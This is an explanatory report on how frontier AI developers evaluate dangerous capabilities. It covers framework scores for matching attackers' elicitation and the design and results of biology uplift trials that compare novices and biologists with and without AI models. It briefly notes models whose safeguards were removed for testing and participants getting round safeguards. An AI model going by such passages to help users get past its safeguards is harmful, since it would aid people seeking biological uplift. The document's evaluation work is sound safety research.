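*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers, for example by testing a retrained model and stating how much computing power the retraining used. These scores are from the paper's 2026 revision.

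| Company | Score for matching attackers' elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, G42, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

The median score for elicitation is 37.5%, about twice the median for the frameworks as a whole (18%), so it is one of their stronger areas. But five companies scored 0%.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company that scored zero could still test its models thoroughly, and one with a high score could do less than its framework suggests. Meta, which scored 50%, said it had tested its open-weight Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not publish the results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that they looked for commitments without assessing their quality.

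Seven of the 12 companies say little or nothing in their frameworks about how later improvements in tools or retraining would affect their test results. Microsoft commits to retesting its models at least every six months, partly to account for such improvements. Retesting helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

No company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. METR reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of its review. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR had included the reference when discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear thresholds.

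## AI biology studies: who the test users are and what they are compared with

Even a model that never refuses can't do laboratory work itself. Someone has to follow its advice, so the danger depends partly on who that person is. An uplift study tests that person together with the model.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study closely resembles a drug trial. Investigators assign participants, usually at random, to use either an AI model or a comparator, most often internet search. Both groups get the same time limit and the same task, which stands in for a dangerous one. The investigators then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two groups' scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, recommends such studies as a closer match to real risks than quizzes, many of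 which are now too easy for current models.

The uplift a study measures depends on how well its participants use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with internet search, and 40% succeed if they also have a model and use it well. Skilled users get a fourfold uplift. But if only a third of the AI group learns to use the model well and the rest gain nothing from it, 20% of the group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be twofold. Participants who use a model badly lower its measured effect, just as patients who skip their tablets lower a drug's. Better training reduces this problem, but leaving safeguards on can make it worse, because a participant whose model refuses to help has little more than internet search.

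A study's time limit can hide uplift by being too short or too long. If a task takes 10 hours with AI and 40 hours without it, everyone fails in an eight-hour study and everyone succeeds in a 50-hour one, so neither study would find any uplift. A 20-hour study would find a huge uplift, because only the people with AI would finish.

Investigators can also underestimate uplift if they drop everyone who fails a first exercise, because they may remove the people whom the model would have helped most. If they recruit only novices, they learn nothing about how much the model helps people who already know enough biology to act on its advice.

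### Three recent studies

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest uplift trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based problems instead. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran its own study of trained biologists and reported the results in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

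| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded or run by | Funded by the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Run mainly by Scale AI and SecureBio | Run by Anthropic |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices | 28 PhD-level biologists |
| Task | Laboratory work with harmless materials | Biology questions and coding problems | A written laboratory plan |
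| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task | 16 hours |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Internet without AI | Internet without AI, and an older AI model |
| Safeguards | Safety filters off | On | Removed from Mythos Preview |
| Dropout | 25 people | None reported in the main text | None reported |
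| Success with AI and without | 5.2% and 6.6% | About 17% and 5% | Significantly better plans with Mythos Preview |
| Relative uplift (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Not stated in the text |

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues designed their trial in ways that should have helped them find uplift. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, far more time than in most such studies. The AI group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI before randomisation. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give statistically significant results.

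The investigators also avoided screening out weak participants. At first, participants had to pass an exercise in measuring liquids before starting the main tasks. So many failed that the investigators lowered the pass mark on the second day, and after ten days they let the remaining participants start without passing.

Even so, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The investigators had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the upper end of the confidence interval, about 17% of people with AI would succeed.

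The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the investigators tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished.

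Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their groups and counted any task they hadn't finished as a failure. This preserves the random comparison but slightly reduces the measured effect. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the whole AI group and 55% of the whole internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. A determined attacker would presumably be more like the people who stayed.

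The small effect has two main explanations, both probably partly right. One is that novices used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

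The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished the task. Comparing the 12 with all 56 had made it look as if most people failed for lack of manual skill.

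That 41% may overstate how well the rest of the group would have done if they had chosen correctly too, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, a model can choose materials and a method entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues used a similar generation of models and the same comparator, yet found a large uplift. Their figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio; accuracy rose about three and a half times. Their participants only had to produce a correct answer or working code, while those in the laboratory had to make something work. This suggests that the choice of task can matter as much as the choice of model.

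On one long problem the uplift disappeared, and participants averaged 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The investigators had given every participant the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a search for information, where AI helps a great deal, into a reading exercise. The participants' instructions also lacked a required section, and some models refused to help. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, investigators can erase most of a model's uplift by giving the control group one good document.

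Participants also got less from the models than the models could provide. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.25, while AI models working alone scored 0.49. The safeguards seem to have made little difference, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting round them.

### Trained biologists and a developer's own model

Uplift trials by developers were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven AI companies and found a trial at only one, Anthropic. That trial used groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days.

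The trial of Claude Mythos Preview was also small, but it included both an internet-only group of six people and a group of ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and those who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6. In an earlier trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged only 5.6, but Opus 4.5 is unlikely to be a better model than Opus 4.6. The participants in that trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped them, and groups of ten can easily differ by chance.

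Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors, but the group's average was well above that. The best plan in the group matters more than the average, though, and it had only two critical errors. A trial with hundreds of participants would probably have produced a better plan. Mythos Preview working alone, with extra tools, averaged 4.0 errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

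### All of these models are now out of date

One of the trial's investigators writes in an essay (METR, 2026) that four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. A good trial takes many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The investigator therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still a good guide.

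Models have improved a great deal since these studies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting. In a system card published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the same test without a human user. In June, Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It says much the same of Fable 5 in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. These are the company's judgements, not results from a trial like Active Site's, but they make it hard to use the 5.2% and 6.6% from 2025 as evidence that today's models are safe.

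### The same result against different comparators

The choice of comparison group can make the same result look alarming or trivial. In a hypothetical study, 30% of people succeed at a task with a new model whose safeguards the investigators have removed. The table shows the uplift against four possible comparison groups.

| What the comparison group uses | Its success rate | Relative uplift from the new model | Question the comparison answers |
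|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 10% | 3.0 | How much has AI added in total? |
| An older AI model | 28% | 1.07 | How much does this new model add? |
| The new model with safeguards on | 15% | 2.0 | How much protection do the safeguards give? |
| Advice from a human specialist | 40% | 0.75 | Could the model replace a specialist? |

Depending on the comparison group, a developer could truthfully say that the new model triples people's chance of success or that it makes almost no difference. Comparison with an older model makes the new one look harmless for the same reason that comparison with high doses of haloperidol made newer antipsychotics look gentle. As with drugs, readers can spot this if the investigators report each group's success rate and not only the ratio.

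A difference from an older model is also much harder to detect. Investigators need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 30%, but about 8,000 in each group for the difference between 28% and 30%. A study of ordinary size would almost certainly report no significant uplift over the older model, even if there was some.

Anthropic has defended internet search as the comparator on the grounds that it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. That was more obviously true when few people used chatbots. Many search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and the investigators in both novice studies had to keep these from the control group, so their comparator is in effect the internet as it was a few years ago. Anthropic now says that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023.

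A fixed baseline like this is the right choice for judging how much danger AI has added overall. If five successive models each raised the success rate by a quarter, together they would triple it.

An older model is the better comparator for deciding whether to release a new one, but only if attackers can actually use the older one. They can use an open-weight model without safeguards, but not a closed model that reliably refuses dangerous requests or that its developer has withdrawn.

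Developers sometimes publish enough results for readers to choose a different comparator. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two results from an earlier Anthropic trial, an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures used the same control group, dividing the first by the second gives Opus 4 an uplift of only about 1.5 over Sonnet 4.

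### Why investigators choose novices and harmless tasks

Nobody could ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so every study has to use a substitute. The laboratory trial needed approval from an ethics board, and outside experts in biosecurity and virology decided whether it was safe to publish. The trial cost $1.9 million and took most of four people's time for more than a year. METR says that finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than the money.

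Novices are a reasonable group to worry about because there are so many of them, and a model that gave them the abilities of a trained virologist would greatly increase the number of potential attackers. Novices are also much easier to recruit for studies than experts, and it is easier to judge whether somebody has followed an established method than whether an expert's new idea would work.

Critics reply that novices are the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay written in response to the Active Site trial, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous, and that the experts' uplift matters more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.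 In a hypothetical case, a model raises novices' chance of success from 1% to 3% and experts' chance from 40% to 50%. The novices' chance triples while the experts' rises by only a quarter, but the experts gain 10 percentage points, compared with 2 for the novices.

The critics seem right that a study of novices can't rule out danger from experts. The practical solution is to report results separately for each skill level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a hacking trial with 157 participants, was designed to compare people at different skill levels, though all of them represented lower-skilled attackers.

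Investigators can also make up for participants' lack of skill with AI by pairing them with experts. For its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with expert users of AI models and asked each pair to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of specialists in plant disease from those of other biologists. The exercise had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it comes closer to what a well-organised team could do than giving participants four hours of training does.

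### How uplift studies can overstate danger

Most substitute tasks are easier than the real task. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, and then make every step work in sequence. Written tasks leave out even more, and Anthropic stresses that the procedure in its trial would be difficult to carry out even for experts with a perfect plan. Testing a model without its safeguards, as AISI did in its hacking tests, also makes it look more dangerous than the public version.

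People often cite tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience, as a further barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on this barrier. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even in these favourable conditions.

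An easier task can overstate how often people would succeed at the real task and still understate how much a model helps them. It raises the success rate in both groups, and if nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, the model has little room to help.
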